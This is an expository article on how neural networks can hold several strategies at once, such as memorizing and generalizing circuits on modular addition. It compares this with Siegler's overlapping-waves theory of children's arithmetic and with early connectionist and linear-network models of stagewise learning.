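# Coexisting strategies in neural networks and the overlapping-waves view of training

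## What it means for a network to hold several strategies at once

A neural network uses adjustable numbers to turn an input into an answer, and training adjusts those numbers. One network can contain several ways of doing the same task. For example, a network that does addition may have memorized some sums and also learned a rule that covers the rest. How much each method contributes to the network's answers can grow or shrink during training.

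Decades before this work on neural networks, the psychologist Robert Siegler argued from studies of children's arithmetic that a child uses several methods side by side for long periods while the frequency of each gradually shifts. He called this view overlapping waves. Neural network training might follow the same pattern, or it might be a series of replacements, in which one method dominates until another takes over, or an accumulation of parts that all keep working. The evidence comes from very different networks and measurements, so quite possibly no single description fits all of it.

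### A network that adds two numbers

Much of the research uses modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Clocks work this way with 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) used 97 as the fixed number, which gives 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs. They used half of the pairs for training and the other half for testing, then replaced 35% of the training answers, roughly 1,650, with random numbers.

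The network is small, with 500 internal units, or neurons. Each neuron has one number for every possible first input and one for every possible second input. It adds the two numbers that match the inputs it receives, squares the sum, and adds a multiple of the square to each of 97 scores, called logits. There is one logit per possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit. The network's 145,500 adjustable numbers are called weights.

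A network starts with random weights, so its answers are random too. Each training step measures how far the outputs are from the given answers as a single number, the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Doshi and colleagues repeated this step 2,000 times. Researchers can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and use them later to examine the network at each stage. Many experiments also apply weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero and so favours solutions that need smaller ones.

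The false answers make the experiment useful because no rule yields them, so a network can reproduce them only by storing them. The test pairs never appeared in training, so the network needs a rule to get them right. The network trained without weight decay both stored answers and used a rule. It scored close to 100% on the training examples, including the false ones, and close to 100% on the test pairs.

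Inside it were two sorts of neuron. In some, the weights rise and fall in a regular wave as the input number runs from 0 to 96; in the others they follow no such pattern. The wave-like neurons add by trigonometry. Squaring the sum of two waves produces, among other terms, a wave in a + b. Once all of these neurons have contributed, the logit for a candidate answer c is close to the average, over the frequencies f in use, of

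cos(2πf(a + b − c) / 97)

When c is the right answer, all these cosines equal 1. For any other c, they take scattered values and cancel, as do the unwanted terms from the squaring, provided there are enough neurons.

Doshi and colleagues tested what each group contributes by ablation, which means removing or neutralizing a component to see what the network can no longer do. They deleted neurons one at a time. When they started with the least wave-like neurons, accuracy on the false answers fell steadily and accuracy on everything else stayed high. When they started with the most wave-like neurons, accuracy on the test pairs fell, but the network still reproduced the false answers. So each group is a circuit, a subset of components that is enough to produce most of a given behaviour. The less wave-like neurons form a memorizing circuit, which stores training examples, and the more wave-like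 neurons form a generalizing circuit, which computes answers by a rule that also works on new examples.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that a circuit typically explains only 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that components outside the circuit may still matter for unusual cases.

### Strategy and mechanism

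A strategy here is a way of getting from a problem to an answer, and it can be identified by its pattern of answers across problems. In the network studied by Doshi and colleagues, the examples with falsified labels distinguish memorizing from applying the rule, because memorizing gives the false answer and the rule gives the true sum. Both strategies give the same answer on correctly labelled examples, so those answers can't show which one produced them.

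A researcher could therefore estimate a strategy's share without looking inside the network, by counting the false answers and true sums it gives on the falsified examples. A strategy's share is how much of the network's behaviour at one checkpoint it accounts for. With moderate weight decay, the network gave the false answer to some of these examples and the true sum to others. With stronger weight decay, it gave the true sum to practically all of them, even though the loss penalised those answers as errors.

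A mechanism is the set of interacting internal parts that carries out a strategy. It can change while the answers stay the same. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a different small network on addition modulo 113, with no false answers in the training data. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes through that data, the loss on training and test examples hardly moved. But the finished network relies on five wave frequencies, and deleting these from the logits did more and more damage to the training answers over that period. The network was giving the same answers by a different mechanism well before the delayed jump in test performance called grokking.

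Two trained networks can also use different algorithms for the same sums. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes in a network's design led to different algorithms. Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle it falls in. The Pizza algorithm works badly when the numbers lie nearly opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the centre, which lowers the logit for the right answer. The two algorithms can therefore give the same answers with different logits, so whether they count as one strategy or two depends on whether one compares only their answers or also their logits.

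A network's answers can also change abruptly while its weights change only gradually. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a network on strings of thirty 1s and 0s to tell whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. While memorizing, the network used the other 27 digits as well. The test loss later dropped sharply, but most of the weights had been shifting smoothly from the memorizing solution to one that used only the first three digits. The drop came when weight decay removed the last weights attached to the irrelevant digits.

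"The mechanism changed" can mean that a network's components changed or that its algorithm did. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that in language models, individual components change during training while the overall algorithm stays the same. Researchers who track only the components could easily mistake this for a new algorithm.

### Three senses of coexistence

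Two strategies can coexist in a network by **adding their scores on the same input**. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, wrote this down for a simulated network with a generalizing circuit G and a memorizing circuit M. For each possible answer y,

logit(y) = w_G · logit_G(y) + w_M · logit_M(y)

where w_G and w_M are the strengths of the two circuits. In the simulation each circuit gives a score of 1 to its own answer and 0 to the rest, and on new examples the memorizing circuit's answer is always wrong. Suppose that w_G is 0.45 and w_M is 0.55. Every new example then comes out wrong. Swap the two values and every new example comes out right. A shift of a tenth in the contributions has taken accuracy from 0 to 100%, which is one reason why a plot of accuracy is a poor guide to what the circuits are doing.

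The added parts can also compensate for each other's errors. One of the Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues examined contained several imperfect copies of the algorithm, each using a different frequency and failing on different input pairs. The network got 32.8% of sums right with only one copy left in place and 91.4% with three.

Mechanisms can also coexist by **handling different inputs**. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives English verbs as an example. A rule turns "jump" into "jumped", but a language model has to memorize that "go" becomes "went". The network with falsified sums is another example, since each group of neurons is indispensable only for its own examples. Mechanisms can divide inputs this way without a switch to select between them. Every neuron in that network contributes to the logits on every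 input, but the group that contributes enough to determine the answer changes with the input.

Finally, a mechanism may be **present but unused or barely used**, and a researcher may still be able to recover it. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the training answers falsified. Judged by their answers to new sums, the networks had largely failed to learn addition. Liu and Lu then found the strongest frequency in each neuron's outgoing weights and kept only that frequency in all of the neuron's weights. The filtered networks added new pairs almost perfectly.

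The rule seems to have been in the weights all along, rather than introduced by the filter, whose designers knew that the solution consists of waves. Two further results support this. First, for waves to add correctly, the offset of the outgoing wave must equal the sum of the two incoming offsets. The filter doesn't change the offsets, and they did match. Second, when Liu and Lu left the weights unfiltered and changed only the function that each neuron applies to its input, accuracy on new sums stayed the same or rose, while accuracy on the false ones fell.

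Selecting the best neurons for generalizing helped far less than filtering all of them, which suggests that the rule and the memorized answers share the same neurons. Doshi and colleagues, by contrast, found a clean split between the two at 35% false answers. A masked rule of this kind still adds something to the logits, but larger contributions outweigh it, so a rule that contributes little differs only in degree from one that is unused.

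Other networks show milder cases of coexistence. Zhong and colleagues found leftover circles in a Pizza network. On their own, these circles reached only 16.7% accuracy, against 99.7% for the main ones, and they hardly affected the network's answers. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the leftover circles formed early to cover the weak spots of the main ones, then lost their influence under weight decay. When Doshi and colleagues added a layer that rescales each neuron's output by a learned factor (BatchNorm), the memorizing neurons survived training, but with reduced output.

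### Three pictures of change

All of this describes a network at one moment. To show change, we can plot each strategy's share against training time, with one curve per strategy and the shares adding up to 100% at every checkpoint.

On the discrete replacement view, the "staircase" that Siegler opposed, a learner uses one way of thinking for a long time, then suddenly shifts to another. Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2023) report such shifts in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*. Siegler describes overlapping waves as "a gradual ebbing and flowing of the frequencies of alternative ways of thinking", in which new ways join and old ones drop out (quoted in Time's *Learning Doesn't Progress the Way You Think It Does*). On the accumulation view, training adds new mechanisms and the old ones keep working.

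| Picture | Strategy shares over training | Ablating the older mechanism late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete replacement | One curve near 100% at almost every checkpoint, with short, steep crossings | Next to no effect |
| Overlapping waves | Broad humps, with two or more curves well above zero for long stretches | Some answers change, fewer the later the checkpoint |
| Accumulation | Older curves sink as new ones join, but level off above zero | Clear damage, even at the end |

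Some cases will not match any row. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes modular-addition networks that start with many candidate circles at different frequencies, of which only a few survive. A plot of these circles would start crowded and thin out, and no new ones would appear.

The plot can also mislead. Because shares add up to 100%, an old mechanism's share must fall when a new one joins, even if the old one works as before. For example, a mechanism that supplied all of a logit supplies only half of it once a second mechanism contributes the same amount. The raw contributions are therefore needed as well as the shares to tell accumulation, where the old mechanism's raw contribution stays level, from a receding wave, where it falls.

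Late ablation can also improve performance, a result the table leaves out. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five key frequencies from the logits of their finished network, the loss fell by 70%. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) tracked three attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, as they contributed to one task in turn. By step 32,000 of 143,000, removing either of the two earlier heads improved the result. An old mechanism that works against the current answer is still active, which is hard to reconcile with strict replacement, and also with accumulation if that means the old parts keep helping.

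If ablating the older mechanism changes nothing, it may be gone, or it may be intact while another one produces the same output. Barez and colleagues list redundant pathways among the reasons strict tests of necessity are hard to pass. To tell the two cases apart, researchers can disable the newer mechanism and check whether the old answers come back, which would show that training never removed the older one.

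## 1984 to 2012: How children's arithmetic led to the overlapping-waves theory

Until the 1980s, many psychologists assumed that children of a given age solve each kind of problem in one way and later switch to a better one. Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, gives two examples. Researchers described five-year-olds as comparing the amount of liquid in two glasses by height alone, and seven-year-olds as understanding what pouring does and doesn't change. They described first and second graders as adding small numbers by counting up from the larger one, and children past third grade as recalling the answers from memory.

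### What averaged solution times hid

To add 3 and 6 by counting up, a child starts at 6 and counts "7, 8, 9". The number of counts equals the smaller of the two numbers, so psychologists call this the min strategy, short for minimum. If children always add this way, solution times should rise linearly with the smaller number. Studies in Europe and North America had found this pattern, both for groups and for individual children.

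In his 1987 study, *The Perils of Averaging Data Over Strategies*, Siegler argued that the min model was wrong despite the evidence for it. He timed kindergarteners, first graders and second graders on simple sums and asked them how they had solved each one. The times averaged over all trials fit the model, which assumes that children count up from the larger number. But the children reported doing this on only 36% of trials. They also described counting from one, recalling the answer, breaking the sum into easier ones (6 + 9 as 6 + 10 − 1) and guessing, and most children used at least three of the five approaches.

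Children may not know how they reached an answer, so Siegler checked their reports by sorting the solution times by reported strategy. On trials where children said they counted up, the min model accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times, more than it did in the pooled data. On trials with any other reported strategy, it always accounted for less than 40%. Sorting would not have produced this difference if the reports had been unrelated to what the children did. Language models' accounts of their own arithmetic need the same kind of check.

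An invented example shows how the average can mislead. Suppose a child counts up on 40% of trials, taking 2 seconds plus 1 second per count. The child recalls the answer in 1 second on another 30% of trials and guesses after 3 seconds on the remaining 30%.

| Smaller number | Counting up (40% of trials) | Recall (30%) | Guessing (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 s | 1 s | 3 s | 2.4 s |
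| 2 | 4 s | 1 s | 3 s | 2.8 s |
| 3 | 5 s | 1 s | 3 s | 3.2 s |
| 4 | 6 s | 1 s | 3 s | 3.6 s |

The averages lie on a straight line. The child counts up on a minority of trials and takes more than 0.8 seconds per count, but a researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that the child always counts up, at 0.4 seconds per count. A straight line can also appear when the child never counts up. If a child uses a 1-second strategy on 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of trials as the smaller number goes from 1 to 4, and a 5-second strategy on the rest, the averages again rise in a straight line. Averaging a network's loss over many examples can mislead in the same way.

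### Choosing between memory and counting

If children have several strategies, something must determine which one they use on a given problem. In 1984 Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed a model that they ran as a computer simulation. In it, each sum has links of varying strength to several possible answers, right and wrong, so that 5 + 3 has a link to 8 but also to 6, 7 and 9. The simulation then works as follows:

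1. It sets a confidence criterion, a threshold that an answer's strength must exceed before the simulation will state it.
2. It retrieves one answer at random, with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total strength.
3. If the answer's strength exceeds the criterion, the simulation states it. If not, it may try again.
4. If no retrieved answer passes, it falls back on counting.
5. The link between the sum and the stated answer grows stronger, whether or not the answer is right.

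In Siegler's illustration, the link from 2 + 1 to 3 has a strength of 0.80 out of a total of 1.00. With a criterion of 0.5 and two attempts at retrieval, the simulation answers "3" from memory 96% of the time. For a sum such as 3 + 5, the strength is spread over several answers, none of which passes the criterion, so the simulation counts. It therefore uses memory on easy sums and counting on hard ones, without any step that measures how hard a sum is.

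Each correct count also strengthens the link between a problem and its answer, until the child can recall the answer faster than count and counting falls out of use. Wrong counts strengthen links to wrong answers too. A child who works out 8 × 4 by repeated addition may add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36. Siegler notes that children make the same kinds of error when they recall products, as do adults under time pressure. But the process tends to correct itself. A multiplication version of the simulation got 8 × 9 wrong on eight of its first ten tries, yet by the end of its learning phase it gave the right answer on 99% of trials, because repeated addition had produced 72 more often than any other number.

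Whether the shift to memory looks gradual or sudden depends on the criterion as well as on the links. Suppose the simulation attempts retrieval once, with a criterion drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A right answer of strength p then has a probability p of being retrieved and a probability p of passing the criterion, so the simulation states it from memory with probability p². As p grows from 0.3 to 0.8, this probability rises smoothly from 9% to 64%. If the criterion is fixed at 0.5 instead, the same growth in p has no effect until p passes 0.5, when the probability jumps from zero to about 50%.

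By 1988 Siegler had generalized the model so that retrieval competed with counting from one and counting up, instead of coming first by default. The simulation recorded how fast and accurate each strategy had been, overall and on each problem, and chose among them in proportion to their strengths. A new strategy received temporary "novelty points" because it would otherwise seldom have had a chance to build a record.

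Like kindergarteners and first graders, this version counted up much more often on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5, and counted from one more often on 5 + 5. Counting up takes one count instead of ten on 9 + 1, but five instead of ten on 5 + 5. Young children find each count slower and more error-prone when they start from a number other than one, and the reduction on 5 + 5 is too small to make up for that.

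### Where new strategies come from

None of these simulations could invent a strategy. To see how children do it, Siegler and Eric Jenkins found four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing how to count up, and gave them seven sums a day for about 30 sessions. Seven of the nine children discovered the strategy, some within five sessions and others only after 25. Some realized that they had found something better, while others said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number.

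The researchers then introduced sums such as 24 + 3, which are very hard to solve by counting from one. These problems triggered a rapid shift to counting up, which rose within two sessions from 15% to 65% of the trials on which children counted at all. Children kept using it when ordinary sums returned.

Until then, simulations of children's learning had relied either on associations, such as the links between sums and answers, or on metacognition, a learner's monitoring of their own thinking. *Strategy Discovery as a Competitive Negotiation between Metacognitive and Associative Mechanisms* (Crowley, Shrager and Siegler, 1997) argued that neither alone could explain why children's strategies vary so much yet stay within sensible limits. *SCADS* (Shrager and Siegler, 1998) presented a simulation that combined the two, and *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes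 the simulation's three metacognitive parts.

An "attentional spotlight" directs resources to strategies that the simulation has not yet mastered. As these become routine, the freed resources go to two rules for improving them. One deletes redundant steps, and the other settles on one order of steps if that order has worked better. Together the two rules could turn counting out 3, then 6, then all 9 into counting up from 6. A filter also checks that a proposed strategy represents both numbers and includes both in the total. For example, the simulation never tries counting the first number twice, because the filter rejects it. Siegler and Shrager added this filter because the preschoolers in the discovery study had found several legitimate strategies but no illegitimate ones over 30 sessions.

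Shrager and Siegler list eight ways in which the simulation behaved like children. It used diverse strategies for long periods and chose adaptively among them. It discovered the same strategies as children, in the same order, without trial and error and without having failed first. It applied new strategies narrowly at first, then more broadly after challenging problems. The match shows that such simple processes can produce this behaviour. It is weaker evidence that children use them, since the designers chose the parts to reproduce what they already knew about children. In particular, they supplied the knowledge in the filter, so the simulation did not have to learn it.

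### A race instead of a choice

In these simulations, only one strategy runs at a time. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that a slow procedure and memory retrieval both start on every trial, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. His example was children's addition, with counting as the procedure.

Each time a person solves a problem, the theory holds, memory stores a separate trace of it, and all the traces race against one another as well as against the procedure. No trace gets faster with practice, but there are more of them. If each has a 10% chance of coming back within half a second, the chance that at least one does so is 10% with one trace, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty. Gains of this sort are large at first and then shrink, which fits the power law of practice, a regularity that psychologists have found in many skills:

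solution time = a + b · N^(−c)

Here N is the number of practice trials, a is the fastest possible time, b is how much there is to gain and c is the rate of learning. Logan simulated the race with procedures and memories of various speeds. On average, the procedure won 21% of races after 16 encounters with a problem and 16% after 32. With a slower memory process, it won 24% after 32. The procedure never got worse, but its share of the answers fell because memory improved, much as an old mechanism's share of a logit falls when a new one joins.

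Timothy Rickard later tested the theory on invented arithmetic tasks and found evidence against it. The power law held within each strategy but not when he pooled the times of both, another case in which an average misrepresents the strategies behind it. By about the 60th encounter with each problem, people in his experiments had shifted completely to memory. A period of mixed strategies can therefore end with one strategy fully replacing the other, at least for a single, heavily practised problem.

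### The separate claims of the theory

Siegler set out the overlapping-waves theory in his 1996 book *Emerging Minds*. It makes several claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the rest:

- A child uses several strategies for the same kind of problem during the same period.
- The child chooses adaptively, using each strategy mostly on problems where it does well compared with the others.
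- The frequencies of the strategies shift gradually with experience.
- Children discover new strategies along the way.
- Old strategies survive long after better ones have arrived.

According to a Grantome summary of Siegler's research grant, children's choices among strategies are adaptive from early in learning and become more so, and their understanding of a subject limits which new strategies they generate.

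The claim that individual children use several strategies has wide support. Lemaire and Brun, in *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, found nine strategies for sums such as 34 + 68. Fifth graders used more of them than third graders did, although the older view held that children were settling on recall by that age. There is also evidence that children choose among strategies adaptively. Macmillan's *Young children's strategy choices in (a) addition, (b) subtraction, and (c) multiplication*, a textbook figure based on Siegler's data, shows that the more often children got a problem wrong, the more often they used a visible strategy such as finger counting. Four- and five-year-olds usually recalled the answer to 2 + 2 and usually counted to solve 4 + 3.

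Old strategies can also last for years. *Is counting hindering learning?* (2020) assessed 166 third and fourth graders to identify those who still often solved simple sums by counting up, and did so accurately. Rickard's result limits the claim but doesn't refute it, because few children see each sum 60 times in close succession under laboratory conditions.

### Testing the waves with growth models

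Gradual change in children's strategies is harder to establish than variety. Boom (2015), in *A new visualization and conceptualization of categorical longitudinal development*, points out that Siegler's drawing of the waves is hypothetical, and that a group's curves need not match any one child's development. Suppose ten children each switch overnight from one strategy to another, one child per week. The group's use of the old strategy then declines steadily by ten percentage points a week, although no child changed gradually.

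Boom's answer was a growth model, which estimates a separate path for each child. It arranges the strategies in order along a single scale of ability, and gives each child a starting point on that scale and a steady rate of progress. With the units scaled to keep the formula simple, a child at position f uses strategy j with probability

P(j) = Φ(τ_j − f) − Φ(τ_{j−1} − f)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below x, and the thresholds τ mark the borders between neighbouring strategies. If a middle strategy has its borders at −1 and 1, a child at −2 uses it 16% of the time, at 0 68% of the time and at 2 again 16%. That is a wave. With borders at −5 and 5, the same formula keeps the strategy above 97% all the way from −3 to 3, which is close to a staircase. The model can therefore describe either pattern, depending on the thresholds that the data yield.

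Van der Ven, Boom and colleagues (2012), in *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning*, applied such a model to 98 children learning single-digit multiplication. Microgenetic studies observe behaviour at short intervals while it is changing, and here the researchers assessed the children weekly for eight weeks. The children's strategies included guessing, finger counting, repeated addition and recall. The results confirmed overlapping waves. Strategy and accuracy were also linked in where children started and in how fast they progressed, and working memory predicted both.

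The limits of the method are easier to see in a later study, *Modelling children's Gear task strategy use with the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model* (de Bordes, Boom and colleagues, 2019), in which 66 children saw chains of connected gears and were asked which way the last one would turn. The crudest real strategy was to trace the motion from gear to gear, and the most abstract was to check whether the number of gears was odd or even. Children got 73% of trials right by tracing and 94% with the odd-or-even rule. The fitted waves overlapped widely, and at one high level of ability the three most advanced strategies were about equally likely.

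The first version of the model fitted poorly, however, and the researchers reached an acceptable fit after dropping one of the ten points at which they had asked children for their strategy and letting two others correlate. They also ordered the strategies beforehand, so the fit makes that order plausible but doesn't test it. The average child moved only about 1.1 units along the scale during the task, less than the typical spread between children at the start. Much of the rise and fall in the fitted curves therefore comes from differences between children, and only a small part from change within each child.

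### Sudden changes, and the reply

Some children change abruptly. In experiments described in Bower's *Learning in Waves*, Martha Alibali taught third and fourth graders to fill in blanks such as 3 + 5 + 4 = __ + 4. Most improved haltingly and went back to old strategies along the way. Abrupt switches occurred mainly among children who started with only one or two strategies and then learned a specific procedure, adding the two numbers that appear on only one side. These children later did much worse on similar problems with multiplication. So the theory seems to describe the usual course of learning but not every child's, and how suddenly children change may depend on how many strategies they start with.

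A study by Siegler and Elsbeth Stern poses a harder problem, because it recorded a sudden change during a discovery. They gave German second graders problems of the form A + B − B, which need no calculation because the answer is A. Of 39 children, 31 did not use this shortcut at first, and the researchers followed them through eight weekly sessions. Nearly 90% of them used the shortcut before they could report it. They answered too fast to have calculated, yet said that they had added and subtracted. Siegler reports that solution times averaged 12 seconds on the three trials before a child's first unreported use, and less than 3 seconds on that first use. Part of this drop follows from the scoring, since an answer had to come within 4 seconds to count as the shortcut, but the change was still abrupt.

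The children did not use the new strategy consistently after discovering it. Those who had practised only problems that the shortcut could solve used it for the rest of the session after their first conscious use of it. A week later, fewer than 35% of them used it on any of the first four problems, but by the end of that session more than 90% were using it again.

Siegler answered the objection by arguing that a change can be sudden in behaviour but gradual in mechanism. He based this on an extended version of SCADS, built with Roberto Araya, that produced the same sequence of discoveries. At first the simulation works through each problem from left to right. With practice, its attention shifts to the last two numbers earlier and earlier, until the shortcut takes over before the calculation begins. The sudden change in behaviour therefore follows many small shifts in attention and activation.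 The simulation also produced all five patterns of behaviour that Siegler and Stern had classified as separate strategies, although it contained only two strategies, full calculation and the shortcut. The other patterns arose when the shortcut interrupted the calculation at different points.

This explains how gradual changes could produce a sudden one, but if every jump in behaviour may conceal a gradual change, behaviour alone can no longer be evidence against the claim that change is gradual. Siegler could read the activations in his simulation directly, but he had to infer the children's from their answers, solution times and what they said.

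## 1989 to 2022: Early networks in which gradual learning produced steps

Researchers can read a neural network's weights, so they can check whether a sudden change in its answers had a gradual cause. In *Parallel distributed processing* (1989), the psychologist James McClelland described a network for the balance-scale task, in which children seem to pass through distinct stages. In *Nature, Nurture, and Connections* (1991), McClelland and Jenkins followed the network's weights through training.

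### McClelland's balance-scale network

A child sees a scale that is held still, with some weights on one peg on each side, and predicts which side will go down or whether the scale will balance. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the centre and compare the products. In 1976, twenty years before he set out the overlapping-waves theory, Siegler argued that children use one of four rules:

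- **Rule 1:** compare only the number of weights.
- **Rule 2:** compare the weights and, if they are equal, compare the distances.
- **Rule 3:** always consider both, but muddle through when they conflict.
- **Rule 4:** compare the products.

McClelland's network has 20 inputs. For each side of the scale, five inputs represent the number of weights, from 1 to 5, and five represent the distance, from 1 to 5. The inputs don't indicate that 4 is more than 3, so the network has to learn the order. Two hidden units receive only the weight inputs and two receive only the distance inputs. All four feed two outputs, "left side down" and "right side down", each with a value between 0 and 1. If the two values differed by more than 0.333, McClelland took the higher one as the prediction. Otherwise he counted the answer as "balance".

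There are 625 possible problems. McClelland assumed that children have more experience with differences in weight than in distance, so he made problems with equal distances five times as common as others in two training runs and ten times as common in another two. Each round of training, or epoch, used 100 randomly drawn problems and was followed by a 24-problem test.

For about ten epochs, the network answered "balance" to every problem. Its answers then fitted Rule 1, were briefly inconsistent, and then fitted Rule 2 and later Rule 3, with Rule 4 appearing occasionally. After the initial period, 85% of its tests fitted one of the rules, compared with about 90% for children. A test counted as fitting a rule even if only about 83% of its answers matched.

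The network's answers fitted a series of rules, although none had been written into it. In one run, the connections that carried weight information were well organized by epoch 20, while those for distance had hardly changed. The distance connections became organized over the next 20 epochs, but the answers still fitted Rule 1 because distance could not push the outputs more than 0.333 apart. Soon afterwards it could do so when the weights were equal, which produced Rule 2. As the distance connections grew stronger, they outweighed the weight information on some conflicting problems, and the answers fitted Rule 3. Although the answers changed from one rule to another, the network's connections kept their sensitivity to weight and added sensitivity to distance.

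McClelland and Jenkins also explain why learning sped up. Connections into a hidden unit have little effect on the answer while the connections out of it are weak, so training hardly changes the incoming connections. The outgoing connections also gain little from training while the hidden unit carries no useful information. As either set improves, training changes the other faster.

The steps depended on two of McClelland's choices. The network would have learned about weight and distance at the same rate if he had given it equal experience of both, and the stages would have been much less clear if he had not used separate hidden units for each.

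### The dispute over sharpness

Critics objected that the network's transitions were not sharp enough. In *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* (1996), Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar repeated the simulations and applied tests from catastrophe theory, which describes how a small, continuous change in a cause can produce a sudden change in its effect. They found no stage transitions in the network.

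Children did show some of the signs of a discontinuous transition. Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, review an experiment by Jansen and van der Maas with 314 children aged six to ten. On six problems with equal weights but unequal distances, scores clustered at none right and all right, with few in between. Another test gradually increased the difference in distance and then reduced it. Partway through, 26 children began to answer correctly and continued to do so. Seven others also switched to correct answers, but switched back only when the difference was smaller than it had been at the first switch. Catastrophe theorists call this lag hysteresis and treat it as sufficient evidence of a discontinuous transition.

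Schapiro and McClelland added random variation to the network's processing and let it keep learning from its own answers during the test. The revised network reproduced the signs that Jansen and van der Maas had found in children, although its connections still changed continuously, so these signs don't establish that the underlying change is discontinuous. They were also based on small numbers, and nine children showed a "sudden jump" even in a control test where the difference in distance never changed. Schapiro and McClelland concede, though, that a few children changed more abruptly than their model did.

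Part of the disagreement was about method. *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development* (2007) examined networks of this kind with latent class analysis, which sorts patterns of answers into a limited number of groups. Schapiro and McClelland declined to rely on such an analysis of the children's data because it assumes that the data come from discrete classes.

### S-shaped learning in linear networks

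The acceleration that McClelland and Jenkins described has an exact mathematical form in linear networks, a simpler kind in which each neuron outputs only a weighted sum of its inputs. A second layer of weights does not let such a network compute anything new, but Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that it changes how the network learns.

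*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives the example of a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the correlations between items and properties into independent patterns. A pattern's strength is how much of the data it explains. One pattern separates animals from plants, and a weaker one separates birds from fish.

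Each layer of weights holds its own version of a pattern, and the network's output depends on the product of the two, a. If the layers start out equal, then

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Learning is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because little error, s − a, remains. It is fastest when the pattern is half learned. Solving the equation gives an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a0)

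Here t is training time, a(t) is the strength of the pattern in the network at that time, a0 is its strength at the start, and s is its strength in the data. The constant τ sets how fast the pattern is learned and is larger when each training step is smaller.

A pattern is half learned when a(t) = s/2, which happens at t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a0 − 1). With a0 = 0.001, this is about 1.33τ for a pattern of strength 3 and about 3.45τ for one of strength 1. The table shows how much of each pattern the network has learned at various times.

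| Training time | Pattern of strength 3 | Pattern of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 12% | 0.7% |
| 1.33τ | 50% | 1.4% |
| 2τ | 98% | 5% |
| 3.45τ | 100% | 50% |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% |

The network learns the weaker pattern without losing the stronger one, so this is accumulation, even though the stronger pattern's share of the total strength falls from 98% at 2τ to 75% at the end of training.

Whether the curves look like steps depends on the starting weights. A pattern of strength 1 always takes about 2.2τ to go from 10% to 90% learned, however small a0 is. But reducing a0 from one thousandth to one millionth widens the gap between the two patterns' halfway points from 2.1τ to 4.4τ. The rises stay equally gradual, but the longer plateau between them makes learning look more like a staircase. A one-layer network shows no such steps. It learns every pattern at the same proportional rate, fast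 at first and then more slowly, and from a start near zero it has learned half of each pattern after about 0.7τ.

Accumulation can also make individual answers worse for a while. Midway through training, the network can tell animals from plants but not birds from fish. Its estimate of how likely a salmon is to fly therefore rises, because some animals fly, and then falls once it learns to tell birds from fish. The fall comes from an added correction, though someone who saw only this answer might conclude that the network had dropped an old strategy.

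The theory makes the strong assumptions that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the weights start out lined up with the patterns in the data. The formula was still a good approximation in simulations that started from small random weights, even for a network with nonlinear neurons, though Saxe and colleagues warned that the nonlinear match probably depends on the problem. The equation contains no weight decay and no way for a learned pattern to fade, so it cannot produce a receding wave. The patterns are parts of a single answer that the network needs in full, rather than alternative ways of reaching it.

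Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, removed the assumption that the weights start out lined up with the patterns in the data. They proved that, if the starting weights are small enough, the weights line up with these patterns early on, while the loss stays where it was. The loss falls only later, as the network learns the patterns, starting with the strongest. It falls in steps when the data contain few patterns, but the steps merge into a continuous decline when there are very many patterns of closely spaced strengths.

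### The neural race

When a network can solve a task in several ways, how quickly it learns each one can determine which it ends up using. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studied this in gated linear networks, where gates switch pathways on or off for each input. The gates let a network compute functions that a purely linear one cannot, but each pathway still learns like a linear network.

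Suppose items can arrive through any of ten input channels, and the network must answer on any of ten output channels. It could learn a dedicated pathway for each of the 100 combinations, or send them all through one shared hidden layer. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but only the shared one works for combinations that never occurred in training. The shared pathway also learns faster, because it learns from examples of every combination, while each dedicated pathway learns from only one. If training covers all 100 combinations, the shared pathway's learning rate in the equations is 100 times that of a dedicated one.

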